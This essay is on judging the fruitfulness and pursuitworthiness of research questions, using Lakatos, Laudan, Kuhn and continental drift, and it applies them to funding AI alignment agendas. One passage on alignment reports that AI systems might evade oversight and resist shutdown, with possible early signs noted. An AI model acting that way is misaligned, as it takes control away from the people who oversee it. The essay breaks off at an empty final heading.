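# Measuring the fruitfulness of research questions in AI alignment and other sciences

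## What makes a research question fruitful?

A research question is fruitful if work on it produces further results, methods, questions or uses beyond its immediate answer. Scientists and funders would like to recognise such questions early, because money and researchers are scarce. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a fund for research on AI alignment, which is roughly the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. The fund's first round drew more than 800 applications, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60. Its staff assessed every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. These criteria describe the proposal, whereas fruitfulness depends on what the research yields once someone has done it,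 which may never happen for the 700 or more applications that were not funded.

### Judging research before anyone has done it

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend described this difficulty as a circle in 1981. Some people object to work on an idea until they have a guarantee that it will perform. Feyerabend called this "putting the cart before the horse", because only work on the idea could supply the guarantee. In *Scientific Promise*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Fischer (2026) thinks this only appears to mean that a scientist who takes up the idea acts on hope and one who turns it down acts on superstition. Investment bankers and poker players also have to choose before they know the outcome, and they can still have reasons for their choices.

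The essay *What Should We Do in Science?* takes a harder version of the circle from the philosopher Jamie Shaw's reading of Feyerabend. Any standard for judging a proposal rests on what scientists believe now, and the research itself may overturn those beliefs. Galileo's programme did not meaningfully fit the accepted knowledge of its time, so a reviewer who required that fit would have rejected it. If this argument is right, people can tell only in retrospect that a line of research was worth the effort. A related argument is that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because describing it in advance would amount to inventing it.

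The essay replies that people can foresee that a question will be answered without foreseeing the answer. For example, physicists cannot say whether fusion power will ever be commercially useful, but they can have good reason to expect that their experiments will settle the matter. This seems right, but it helps more with judging a question's chance of success than its fruitfulness, which depends on what people do once they have the answer.

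Nickles (2015), in *Heuristic Appraisal at the Frontier of Research*, goes back to a paradox in Plato's *Meno*. If we already know the answer to a question, there is nothing to look for, and if we don't, we would not recognise it when we found it. Researchers escape the paradox because they are rarely in either position. They have clues, which can mislead them, and Nickles calls weighing these clues "heuristic appraisal". Nickles concedes that strong clues come from detailed knowledge of a field, and research that would open a new field has little of it to draw on. This matters for any attempt to measure fruitfulness, because it means the clues are weakest for the research with the most potential to change a science.

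Rachel Laudan and Larry Laudan (1989), in *Dominance and the disunity of method*, took up a second difficulty, the "problem of innovation", which is how it can be rational to work on a new theory. Good scientists demand a lot of evidence before they accept a theory, and a new one has usually passed fewer tests than its established rivals and been worked out in less detail. Yet if nobody works on it, nobody will gather the evidence that would make it acceptable. Hans Reichenbach and other logical positivists had left the development of theories to historians, sociologists and psychologists, and kept for philosophy the question of whether scientists have good grounds for the theories they choose.

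The usual answer now, which Larry Laudan proposed in 1977, distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means working on it, which requires only some reason to think the work will produce results. For example, on Eli Lichtenstein's account, which Fischer follows, Copernicus had no complete system to set against Ptolemy's. He judged that further revision was unlikely to make the Ptolemaic systems both simpler and more accurate, and that a new starting point might do better. His dispute with his contemporaries was mainly over which approach would improve with more work.

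The Laudans' own answer in 1989 was that scientists in the same field don't all use the same standards. Some can therefore accept a new theory early, and the field reaches consensus when one theory is better than its rivals by everyone's standards. This explains how a rational community can innovate, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two untested theories.

### Fruitfulness, importance, tractability and truth

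Solving a problem does not always open up new research, as Nickles illustrated in 1989 with two famous solutions. Nineteenth-century mathematicians wanted to know whether a finite set of invariants, algebraic expressions that stay the same under certain changes of variables, is always enough to build all the rest. David Hilbert proved that it is, and in Fischer's retelling of the contrast, this marked the end of a research programme. James Watson and Francis Crick also solved a long-standing problem when they worked out the structure of DNA, but their solution suggested how genetic material copies itself, and a new field grew from it.

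Hilbert left the study of invariants and never returned. But his method, which was direct and gave no recipe for calculating the invariants, foreshadowed the abstract algebra of the twentieth century, according to a history on MacTutor, the University of St Andrews's mathematics archive. Although answering the question closed the field, the method went on to be useful elsewhere, so counting later papers on invariants would miss most of the value of Hilbert's work.

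Importance is how much the answer itself matters. Whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy matters a great deal to the people who take it, even if the answer suggests nothing further to study. Tractability is how likely researchers are to get an answer with the time and tools they have. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a system that generates research questions and makes a similar distinction, ranking them separately for "scientific priority" and "execution priority". A question can be both important and tractable even if its answer leads to no further research.

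Fruitfulness is also different from truth. When Barry Marshall and Robert Warren proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, much of the research at the time favoured stomach acid as the cause. Their theory was not yet acceptable, but it gave researchers a great deal to do. Conversely, the philosopher Ernan McMullin pointed out that some of the best-established theories leave very little research to do. Nickles argues that many of the big conceptual breakthroughs were seriously false or even self-contradictory at first, and that scientists often value a supposed truth mainly as a basis for more work. Even if Nickles is only partly right, evidence for a theory is poor evidence that the theory will be fruitful.

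Philosophers in this area most often use the term pursuitworthiness. A line of research is pursuitworthy if it deserves effort now, given its likely gains, the resources it needs and the alternatives. Thomas Kuhn had listed fruitfulness among the values that guide scientists in choosing theories. Fischer prefers pursuitworthiness because a fruitful theory may not deserve effort if a more fruitful one is available, and a theory with modest prospects may deserve it if nothing better is available. Pursuitworthiness also depends on the person, since a philosopher can think climate research is well worth doing but have no reason to take it up. Fruitfulness is therefore one of several factors in deciding what to work on.

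### Kinds of judgement

People judge fruitfulness at different times and for different purposes, and mixing these judgements causes much confusion. An ex ante judgement comes before the research, and a post hoc judgement comes after the results are in. Funders need ex ante judgements, but most of the available data, such as citation counts, support only post hoc ones. A strong record may be a reason to expect further success, and Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan both built accounts of scientific progress that look to the record. But this inference assumes that the past is a guide to the future, which is often what is in dispute. Fischer also warns that a verdict on past research may be anachronistic, applying standards that nobody held at the time.

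A judgement can also be comparative or absolute. A comparative judgement ranks one project against another, which is difficult because projects produce different kinds of things, and there is no agreed way to compare a new theorem with a new instrument. An absolute judgement is about whether a project is worth its cost at all. This requires some way of relating money to knowledge, and nobody has a convincing one for basic research. A committee with a fixed budget can mostly rely on comparative judgements, but a government deciding how large the budget should be also needs absolute ones.

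Finally, the value of research may be epistemic (it improves or adds to knowledge) or practical (it improves health, wealth or safety). The distinction is not sharp. Basic research on cells may have epistemic value because it answers theoretical questions that are holding back cancer research, but the ultimate purpose of cancer research is to cure cancer.

### Questions, projects, papers and programmes

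What people are judging also matters. Philosophers have written about the promise of theories, models, ideas, experiments, questions, projects and whole research programmes, and a judgment about one does not carry over to the others. A thriving programme may include dozens of questions that produced nothing useful. A project may fail to answer its question but produce a widely used technique. A paper may bear on several questions, each of which may be studied in hundreds of papers over fifty years.

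Most measures apply only to papers, because a paper has a date, named authors and a list of references, and other papers cite it. Nobody keeps comparable records of questions. Evaluations of AI systems that do research also tend to measure what is easy to count rather than what matters. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) defines the impact of research much as this section defines fruitfulness, by whether it redirects later inquiry, improves methods, enables further discoveries or adds to lasting knowledge. It observes that evaluations typically rely on what can be measured right after a run, such as success on a task.

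*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) is a rare attempt to measure questions themselves. Mao treats a question as a bet on where inquiry should go next and uses later literature to settle it. In the pilot, a system generated ten astronomy questions using only literature from before 2021. Mao then froze the wording and searched 1,891 papers from 2021 to 2026 for evidence on each question. A judge classified each question as answered, partly addressed, posed by others but still open, or ignored, and separately recorded what had become of its premise. Later papers had taken up all ten questions and answered two. One of the two concerned a surprisingly low estimate of the water on the planet HD 209458b, which three independent analyses later refuted.

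Ten out of ten is a low bar. In a larger test, later papers engaged with 73% of the questions from random templates and 96% of those from a language model prompted directly. The labels are also unreliable. Two people who independently labelled 90 items reached an agreement score of only 0.17, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. Mao concludes that the categories themselves failed the test, and grants that attention follows fashion and that an excellent question can be ignored because researchers lack the instrument to study it. The labels also record only whether a question was answered, while its fruitfulness depends on what the answer led to.

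### AI alignment

The AI Security Institute describes alignment research as looking for ways to make and use AI so that it does what people intend without causing harm, and stays under human oversight and control. Researchers pursue several agendas, or connected sets of questions and methods. Some try to work out what is happening inside a model, for instance, and others look for ways people can supervise systems more capable than they are. The agendas compete for modest sums. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and the institute's fund has since grown to £27 million. Choosing among agendas is hard partly because the systems of most concern may not exist yet, and methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones. According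 to Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control becomes possible if systems can evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. The report, published in February 2026, noted possible early signs of such behaviour and wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is.

Success is also hard to observe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can safely put a powerful AI system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers instead study proxies, such as tests of honesty or small models deliberately made to misbehave, and must then judge how well the results apply to the system they care about. The paper counts choosing between research directions among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Other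 sciences have got by with flawed judgement because later work corrected it. Physicists, for example, eventually gave up the aether, the medium they had supposed light waves travel through. In alignment, the correction might come only after someone has deployed a dangerous system. Alignment research may also have a deadline. When the institute launched its fund in 2025, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said that progress was "not happening fast enough" relative to the pace of AI development, as DIGIT reported. Nickles reckons that innovations typically take at least ten times as long to mature as funders' accounting periods allow. An agenda could therefore be the most fruitful over thirty years and still be the wrong one to fund, if its results arrive after the systems they were meant for.

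## Does a research programme's past progress show that its open questions are worth pursuing?

The easiest evidence to collect about a line of research is what it has already produced. Funders can examine this record even though they cannot know what the research will yield in the future. Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan both relied on it. Lakatos asked whether a programme was still leading scientists to new facts or only accounting for facts they already knew, while Laudan asked how fast it was solving problems.

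### Lakatos's account of progress

Imre Lakatos set out to revise Karl Popper's view that scientists should say in advance which observations would make them give up a theory, and give it up if those observations occur. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos (1978) objected that scientists do not behave like this and are often right not to. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, everyone in the field knew that it could not properly explain the motion of the moon. Popper's rule, applied strictly, would have required scientists to give up what became one of the most successful theories in physics.

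Lakatos therefore judged whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. The theories in a programme share a "hard core" of assumptions that its supporters have decided not to question. In Newton's case these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To predict anything, scientists also need further assumptions, such as how the atmosphere bends light or how many planets there are. These form a "protective belt" around the core. When a planet isn't where they predicted, Newtonians keep the core and change the belt. They may propose an unknown planet and calculate its mass and position. Lakatos called the rule that protects the core the "negative heuristic".

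The "positive heuristic" is a rough plan for building the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet orbiting a fixed, point-like sun. This contradicted his own third law, so he let both bodies orbit their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave them size and spin, and let them pull on one another. Hardly any of these changes came from an observation. Newton knew that his early models were false and roughly what would replace them. A programme's open questions therefore come mostly from its plan, and scientists can set many anomalies aside while the plan still gives them useful work to do.

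To measure progress, Lakatos compared each version of a theory with the one before. A change is theoretically progressive if the new version keeps what the old one got right and predicts some new fact. It is empirically progressive if tests then confirm at least some of the new predictions. A programme degenerates when its supporters change the belt only to accommodate facts they already know. Lakatos required theoretical progress at every step but empirical progress only now and then, because confirmation can take decades. He also held that a run of successful predictions was not enough if scientists got them by patching the theory in ways unrelated to the plan.

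A new fact here means one that earlier knowledge made improbable or even impossible, so seeing another dropped stone fall does not count. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, and it came back after both men had died. This was a striking success because comets had usually been seen as warnings from God.

Novelty can be hard to recognise. In 1885 a Swiss schoolteacher, Johann Balmer, found a formula for the wavelengths of some of the light that hydrogen gives off. Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom implied the same formula, so it seems only to have explained an old fact. Lakatos argued that Bohr had predicted a new fact, that the differences in energy between an electron's orbits follow the formula. But physicists would count this as a separate fact only after they came to trust Bohr's theory, which took years of success elsewhere. The kinetic theory of heat,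 which treats heat as the motion of atoms, likewise seemed to lag behind its rival for decades, until work in 1905 on the jittering of tiny particles put it ahead.

John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes thought that a fact supports a theory equally well whether it was discovered before or after the theory. This is a serious objection if the aim is to show that a theory is true, but it has less force for fruitfulness, because new facts are part of what makes research fruitful. Copernicus's followers predicted the phases of Venus, while the followers of his rival Tycho Brahe accounted for them afterwards. Even if both theories had fitted the phases equally well, only Copernicus's had given astronomers a reason to expect them. Still, a programme's record depends partly on luck. Lakatos accepted that the same theories and evidence could count as progress or degeneration depending on which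 came first.

### Bohr's atom, 1913 to 1925

Lakatos's longest case study is Bohr's programme. Ernest Rutherford had pictured the atom as a small planetary system, with electrons circling a nucleus. According to the accepted theory of electromagnetism, such an atom should collapse. Bohr put this conflict aside and assumed that electrons have only certain stable orbits, and that an atom gives off light only when an electron passes from one orbit to another. These assumptions were the programme's hard core. He planned to start with hydrogen, a circular orbit and a fixed nucleus, and then move on to elliptical orbits, a moving nucleus, larger atoms and molecules.

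Bohr's first model implied several series of hydrogen wavelengths beyond the two that physicists already knew, and experimenters found three of them between 1914 and 1924. But the model also seemed to fail at once, because it could not account for a series of lines that Edward Pickering had seen in the light of a star and Alfred Fowler had produced in a tube of hydrogen and helium. Both took them for hydrogen lines. Bohr replied that they came from helium atoms that had lost an electron, and correctly predicted that they would appear in a tube of helium and chlorine. Fowler then pointed out that the model's wavelengths for these lines were slightly wrong. Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as fixed to simplify the calculation, and once he allowed for its motion, the predicted wavelengths matched the measured ones. Fowler soon joined the programme. In 1915 Arnold Sommerfeld worked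 out the elliptical orbits, added corrections from Einstein's relativity, and derived the fine splitting of hydrogen's lines that Albert Michelson had observed in 1891.

By the early 1920s the plan was nearly exhausted. Bohr's formula for the light of two-atom molecules did not fit the measurements. His followers made it fit by replacing the term *m*² with *m*(*m* + 1), but they had no other reason for the change. The spectral lines of sodium and similar metals came in unexplained pairs, and in 1924 Alfred Landé introduced a special rule to account for them. A year later Samuel Goudsmit and George Uhlenbeck suggested that the electron spins, although its surface would then have to move faster than light. Experimenters were now finding facts faster than theorists could predict them. Meanwhile Louis de Broglie had proposed a rival, wave mechanics, which explained Bohr's rules, led to the discovery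 of a new effect and soon replaced Bohr's programme.

Lakatos warned readers to take some of this with "tons of salt", because he had tidied the history to bring out its logic. For example, he included the electron's spin in Bohr's original plan, but admitted in a footnote that Bohr accepted the idea only in 1926. The programme's early success was some evidence that the later steps in the plan would work, but it was weaker evidence than it looks if Lakatos added some of those steps afterwards.

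The case also shows that a programme's open questions can be worth pursuing even when the programme is degenerating. By Lakatos's standard, the spinning electron and the *m*(*m* + 1) term belong to the programme's decline, but physicists kept both, and the new theory explained them. The question of why sodium's lines come in pairs was well worth pursuing in 1925, although the programme in which physicists had raised it was nearly finished. A degenerating record is therefore better evidence against a programme's core assumptions than against its open questions.

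### Feyerabend's objection and the reply

Bohr's programme rose and fell in about twelve years, but others have taken much longer. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measurements disagreed, and his supporters blamed impure samples. They improved purification methods, but the weights of some elements still were not whole numbers. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the idea had no foundation, though in 1886 William Crookes still thought there was some truth in it. After 1910, Rutherford's school finally showed that atoms of different weights can behave identically in every chemical reaction, so chemists had been weighing mixtures. A century after Prout proposed it, his idea became central to atomic theory.

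Paul Feyerabend objected to Lakatos's whole account on the grounds that what looks like degeneration may be the beginning of a much longer advance. He argued that the standard can guide people only if it comes with a time limit, and Lakatos gave none. Someone who stays with a failing programme can always say that the recovery is still to come, so the standard forbids nothing. Feyerabend called it a verbal ornament. Kuhn similarly complained that Lakatos owed his readers criteria they could use at the time. Lakatos could hardly add a time limit without condemning some of his own examples, and he had written that one can be "wise" only after the event.

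In his reply, Lakatos accused both critics of confusing the appraisal of a programme with advice about whether to pursue it. He held that a scientist may stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it. "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game," he wrote, provided that the player does not deny the risk. Feyerabend seems to have won this point, since Lakatos's standard rules out only dishonesty about how well a programme is doing.

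But Lakatos added in the same 1971 reply that people who stay with a degenerating programme can mostly do so only in private. He said journal editors should refuse their papers, which will generally restate the old position or explain away the evidence against it, and research foundations should refuse them money. He granted that such decisions may be controversial, and compared them to those of a jury that uses common sense under a judge's direction, with a right of appeal.

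This is advice, but it does not follow from a record of past successes and failures. A foundation pays for future work, so a poor record is a reason to refuse funding only if poor records tend to continue. Lakatos gave no evidence that they do, and he insisted that a programme lagging badly behind may still recover. To justify refusing funding because of a poor record, he needed some estimate of how long a decline usually lasts, which is close to the time limit that Feyerabend had asked for. Lakatos had also urged scientists to shelter new programmes from established rivals "for a while". A foundation would then have to distinguish a programme that has not yet produced anything from one that no longer does, and to decide how long "a while" is.

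Refusing to fund a programme because of its poor record can also make that record worse, whatever the merits of its ideas. A theorist may be able to continue without funding, but Prout's supporters needed laboratories and would have produced fewer results without money.

The advice to editors is easier to defend than the advice to foundations, because an editor can check whether a finished paper predicts anything new, while a foundation has to forecast. A funder can still adopt Lakatos's demand that a programme's record of successes and failures be public at all times. It could require applicants to list what their programme predicted, which predictions failed, and what they changed afterwards. This would not determine whom to support, but it would make it harder for applicants to hide the risk.

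Prout's case also shows why an idea's later success doesn't settle whether people should have kept working on it. His supporters were trying to purify elements chemically, which could never have removed the difficulty, and the answer came from a different programme. Stas may have been right to stop work in 1860, even though Prout's idea turned out to have considerable merit.

### Laudan's rate of progress

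Laudan dealt with the problem by giving pursuit its own standard. As Fischer describes the proposal, scientists should accept the theory that has solved the largest number of significant problems, but work on the one that is solving new problems fastest. Suppose one tradition in chemistry has solved 200 problems over a century but only two in the last decade, while its rival has solved 15, all in the last decade. By Laudan's standards, a chemist should accept the old tradition and work on the new one. Laudan claimed it is always rational to pursue a tradition that is progressing faster than its rivals.

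His example was John Dalton's atomic theory. In the dominant theory of Dalton's time, "elective affinities", each element combines more readily with some elements than with others. This theory had gathered support for a century and explained many reactions. Dalton's theory explained fewer and faced serious problems. But it implied that substances combine in fixed ratios and their multiples, so chemists could work out the relative weights of atoms from the weights of the elements in a compound. This gave them a long list of measurements to make, and a reason to work on a theory they had good grounds not to accept.

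It makes some sense to choose a field by its rate of progress. Fischer suggests that a fast-moving field tends to raise new questions quickly, so newcomers can find easy ones, while in a slow field others have probably answered the easy ones already. But fast progress also uses up easy questions. Someone deciding whether to join a field would therefore want to know whether new questions are appearing as fast as scientists answer the old ones, since progress will otherwise slow.

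### Problems with using the rate

The most serious difficulty is that a new idea has no rate of progress yet. Fischer points out that a theory can build up a record only after some scientists have decided to work on it, so those scientists must have had another reason. Dalton's example illustrates this better than it illustrates Laudan's rule. Atomism was attractive at the start because it showed chemists what to measure. Its string of results came later, so its rate of progress can explain why later chemists joined but not why the first ones did. This limits the rate's usefulness in a young field such as AI alignment, where many agendas have only a short record.

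Even when a programme has a record of progress, the trend may not last. A physicist who applied Laudan's rule in 1922 would have chosen Bohr's programme, which had been remarkably successful for nine years but would last only a few more. Nobody could have predicted this from its rate of progress. Still, the choice would not necessarily have been a bad one, because the programme's problems carried over to wave mechanics.

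The verdict also depends on the period over which progress is measured. Physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012 and have since searched for further fundamental particles without any conclusive result. Some of them now want new colliders that would cost billions. Fischer observes that their programme is progressing slowly if judged on its record since 2012, but is among the great successes of science if judged on the twentieth century and the first years of this one. Laudan did not say which period to use. Neither record addresses the main argument for a new collider, that it would reach unexplored energies, because a decade of searching at lower energies is only weak evidence about what lies above them.

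Solved problems are also hard to count. Bohr's treatment of Fowler's lines could count as one solved problem or two, since he first identified the source of the lines and then corrected their wavelengths. Problems also differ in importance. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, notes that a programme is less worth pursuing if the many new problems it promises to solve are uninteresting. But as Fischer says, people who disagree about a programme will usually disagree about the importance of its problems too. Supporters will count more generously than critics, so the rate at which a programme solves problems will seldom settle an argument between them.

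The number of confirmed predictions is a poor measure of progress in fields where predictions are easy to confirm. Lakatos took an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In physics, a better experiment usually makes a theory harder to confirm, because the prediction has to match a more precise measurement. In much of psychology, a better experiment makes a theory easier to confirm, because the theory often predicts only that two groups will differ in a certain direction, and a larger or more precise study is more likely to find some difference. A programme of this kind can confirm many predictions without researchers learning much. Lakatos suspected that a lot of work in social psychology was like this. Even if he was unfair to the field, a funder who rewards the number of confirmed predictions will encourage researchers to make easy ones.

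Finally, a programme's rate of progress depends on how many people work on it. Fischer mentions in a note that a line of research may stall only because everyone is busy with something that seems more promising. Suppose that 200 people solve 20 problems a year in one programme, and five people solve one a year in another. The large programme is 20 times as fast, but the small one solves twice as many problems per researcher. Dividing by the number of researchers helps, but it doesn't show what would happen if 50 more joined the small programme, since the five may already have solved the easiest problems or may be unusually good. Slow progress can also drive researchers away, which slows it further. Lakatos remarked that setbacks lead many scientists to leave for programmes where success comes more easily.

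### What a record can still tell a funder

These objections rule out Laudan's claim that following the rate of progress is always rational, but a programme's record still has some value. Lichtenstein treats the rate as one of several grounds for pursuit, and allows that past fertility may sometimes be evidence that a theory is still fertile. Fischer takes a similar view, and thinks Ernan McMullin distinguished too sharply between a theory's proven and untested fertility.

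Past progress best supports pursuing the next questions when they resemble the last ones and need the same tools. By 1914 Bohr had dealt with hydrogen and with helium that had lost an electron, and he had corrected for the motion of the nucleus. This gave physicists good reason to expect that the next refinement would also work, but much less reason to expect success with large molecules, which came later in the programme's plan and needed mathematics that nobody had yet developed.

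A little evidence suggests that forecasts of research hold up better over short periods. Jamie Shaw looked at studies that compare reviewers' scores with later success and, according to Fischer, concluded that success is somewhat predictable for up to about five years but not beyond. These studies test reviewers' opinions rather than programmes' records, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts based on past progress. Still, they suggest that a funder should be wary of using a programme's last decade to plan its next three decades.

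A funder who wants to use the rate can make it less arbitrary by choosing the period and listing the important problems before anyone counts, and by recording how many people worked on each programme. If the rate has fallen, it also helps to find out why, since the researchers may have left or be waiting for an instrument, rather than having tried everything in the plan. In particle physics, the record since 2012 is a fair reason to doubt that a few more years of the same searches at the same energies will turn up a new particle. But the decision about spending billions is whether to build a larger collider, and the record is a much poorer guide to whether that would find one.

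## What signs of promise can an untested idea show?

A new idea has no record of results, so anyone who thinks it deserves work has to point to something else. Thomas Kuhn gave a brief answer in a 1977 essay, where he listed five values that guide scientists when they choose between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He called a theory fruitful if it reveals new phenomena or previously unnoticed connections between known ones. He thought fruitfulness especially important in the decisions scientists actually make, but he wrote very little more about it.

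### The puzzle of promise

An established paradigm, Kuhn's term for a way of doing research modelled on past successes, has already solved many problems. A new one has solved few, so it is unclear what could justify a scientist's confidence in its future. The philosopher Chris Haufe calls this the "puzzle of promise" in his 2024 book *Fruitfulness*. Schindler and Duerr (2025) set out his argument in their review, *Chris Haufe's Fruitfulness*.

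Kuhn at first appealed to faith, and Haufe thinks the five values are no improvement. The only reason he finds in Kuhn for trusting them is that scientists reward one another for satisfying them. By that reasoning, hilariousness would be just as good a sign of promise if scientists rewarded hilarious theories. Schindler and Duerr reply that Kuhn never reduced the values to rewards and meant to present science as the best example of a rational enterprise.

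Haufe thinks a promising idea gives scientists a way to set up problems so that they can solve them. For example, Newton's treatment of elliptical orbits also works for orbits along any other conic section, so success with one kind of orbit was a reason to expect success with the rest. Scientists treat an early result as a sample of what a method can do, and try the method on other problems. Seventeenth-century mathematicians took up techniques that later grew into calculus well before anyone could justify them properly. Haufe values simplicity for a similar reason, since simple theories are easier to use, whether or not they are true.

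Schindler and Duerr object that Haufe says little about what a scientific problem is, or what makes one solvable. This is a serious gap, because a scientist needs to know this when deciding whether to take up an idea. Haufe also holds that an analogy's validity depends largely on agreement within a field, which makes it hard to see how a whole field could be wrong about one. The reviewers add that he undervalues solved problems. Newton's *Principia* and Darwin's *Origin of Species* contained impressive successes from the start, which gave readers some reason to expect more.

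Haufe defines fruitfulness as the unexpected production of several families of solvable problems, which also makes it hard to measure in advance, because nobody can foresee what is unexpected. At most, people can judge whether an idea makes one family of problems solvable, and they can check this with little effort by trying the idea on a few of those problems.

### Fertility and analogies

In 1976, Ernan McMullin distinguished a theory's proven fertility from its untested fertility. Proven fertility is the theory's actual success in dealing with problems and anomalies, and McMullin counted it as a reason to accept the theory. Untested fertility is the likelihood that the theory will lead to interesting extensions, solve outstanding problems, unify separate areas or open up new ones. Fischer observes that McMullin did not specify what gives a theory this potential or how to detect it.

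Daniel Nolan later argued that untested fertility is only the chance that a future version of a theory will do better on other virtues, such as predictive power. If Nolan is right, untested fertility is what the signs of promise are supposed to indicate, not a sign itself, so a reviewer who gives a proposal a high score for "fertility" has stated a conclusion without giving a reason for it.

In 1992, Laurie Anne Whitt proposed signs that a theory is promising. Some depend on the theory's record, such as whether scientists have refined its concepts by using them or extended it to new problems without special assumptions. But two of the signs, a useful analogy and a strategy for experiments, can be present from the start.

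An analogy, in Whitt's sense, carries relations over from a familiar system to an unfamiliar one. Whitt set four conditions for a useful one, which Fischer illustrates with Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the hydrogen atom to the solar system:

- **Specificity:** Scientists understand the familiar system well. Physicists could calculate the motions of the planets in detail.
- **Validity:** The theory of the familiar system is well established, as the theory of gravitation was.
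- **Clarity:** The parts correspond precisely. The nucleus stands for the sun and the electron for a planet, and in both systems the central body is much the heavier and lies far away relative to the size of the body circling it.
- **Open-endedness:** Some of the similarities are still unknown, so the analogy gives scientists something to look for. Rutherford's left them with quantities in the atom to work out.

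An analogy stops being a sign of promise once scientists have followed it up fully. Rune Nyrup adds that analogies save effort, since scientists who can already model one system do not have to learn to model an analogous one from scratch.

Rutherford's analogy meets all four of Whitt's conditions, but it failed at an important point, since planets stay in their orbits and his atom should have collapsed. Bohr got round this by assuming stable orbits that have no counterpart in the solar system, and his successful programme grew from that assumption. The analogy was therefore valuable partly because it showed physicists where atoms and planets differ, which Whitt's conditions would not have helped anyone foresee.

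Whitt's other sign of promise is an experimental strategy, which usually includes an extra assumption that makes a theory testable. John Dalton could not work out the relative weights of atoms without knowing how many of each a compound contained, so he assumed that compounds are as simple as possible. He took water, for instance, to have one atom each of hydrogen and oxygen. That formula was wrong, but the assumption allowed chemists to start measuring. Whitt held that such a strategy is more promising if varied evidence supports it, or if scientists have a powerful new instrument. Fischer complains that Whitt does not explain what makes an instrument powerful. Dalton's case suggests that a strategy can be productive even when its main assumption is false, so the evidence for the assumption may not be the best guide to the strategy's promise.

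### Potential coherence and continental drift

Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer developed a more systematic list in *Epistemic justification in the context of pursuit* (2014). They started from the philosopher Laurence BonJour's theory that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. A new theory rarely fits together as well as an old one, so Šešelja and Straßer ask whether it could eventually do so. They compare a new theory to a painter's sketch, which nobody should criticise for lacking the detail of a finished painting. A critic can still see whether the sketch captures something that the finished paintings do not.

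They look for four things. The theory should offer significant explanations, either by explaining what its rivals explain badly or not at all, or by treating a central problem in a new way. It should have a unified core and connections with other theories, especially theories that its rivals don't connect with. Consistency counts in its favour, although they tolerate contradictions in a young theory. Finally, it should have what they call a "programmatic character", a plan for continuing research despite the theory's problems and working towards solving them. Over time, they expect the theory to solve some of these problems, or at least to gain a plan for more of them.

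*Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach*, by Šešelja, includes a chapter written with Erik Weber that applies a version of these criteria to continental drift. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single mass and later moved apart. Most geologists rejected the idea, and many thought it did not even deserve further work. They accepted it only in the 1960s.

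Wegener's hypothesis of continental drift could explain why similar fossils appear on both sides of an ocean, and why similar earthworms do too, although they cannot swim across. One rival theory, that the continents had always been in place, could not explain this. The other was that the earth had shrunk as it cooled, and that land bridges once joined the continents and then sank. But geologists already had good evidence that continents consist of lighter rock floating on denser rock, so a land bridge could not have sunk. Wegener needed only one hypothesis to explain both the fossils and the matching rock formations on opposite coasts.

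The main objection to continental drift was that nothing seemed able to move a continent. Wegener suggested tidal forces and a force from the earth's rotation, but according to the historian Homer Le Grand, they were too weak by a factor of nearly a million. Šešelja and Weber argue that he nevertheless had a reasonable plan. Many geologists already believed in a mobile layer beneath the crust. Wegener estimated that the ocean floor was at most 5 km thick and the continents about 100 km, so a continent would move mostly through the mobile layer and push aside only a thin crust. When the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys objected that earthquake waves show that the earth's interior is rigid, Wegener answered that rock can be rigid under a brief shock and still flow under slow pressure.

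The theory also improved. In 1923 Alexander du Toit, an expert on South African geology, went to South America to compare the two coasts. He found the rocks so similar that he estimated the continents had once been no more than 800 km apart. Arthur Holmes proposed that currents in the earth's mantle, driven by radioactive heat, could carry the continents. Šešelja and Weber conclude that it was irrational to reject drift as unworthy of pursuit, even though geologists had good reason not to accept it yet.

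Šešelja and Weber argue persuasively that drift was worth pursuing, but their case is weak evidence for the criteria because everyone knows that drift was eventually accepted. Elsewhere the thesis gives an example of a theory that was not worth pursuing, Immanuel Velikovsky's claim that Venus had passed close to the earth and caused events such as the parting of the Red Sea, but that claim is too easy to reject to be much of a test. A better test would have judges score a range of theories from the same period, including respectable ones that failed, without knowing which had succeeded. The requirement for a plan also looks easy to meet. Šešelja and Weber give Wegener credit even for proposing forces that proved too weak, since geologists could investigate whether they were strong enough. By that standard, almost any guess that scientists can check would meet the requirement.

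Šešelja also says that several of the account's terms, such as "explanation", "central problem" and "unified core", are deliberately undefined. Scientists of each period have to define them. This makes the criteria flexible, but people who disagree about a new theory often disagree about these definitions too.

One reason to pursue such theories is that science needs alternatives in case its best theories fail. Virmajoki (2023), in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, points out that this assumes a certain kind of future, since work on alternatives may be wasted if no crisis comes. Virmajoki argues that a research programme is worth pursuing only relative to some goal or possible future, and that philosophers should say which futures their criteria are meant to prepare science for. Even an unlikely crisis can justify some preparation if it would be serious enough.

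### Reasons to inquire and reasons to believe

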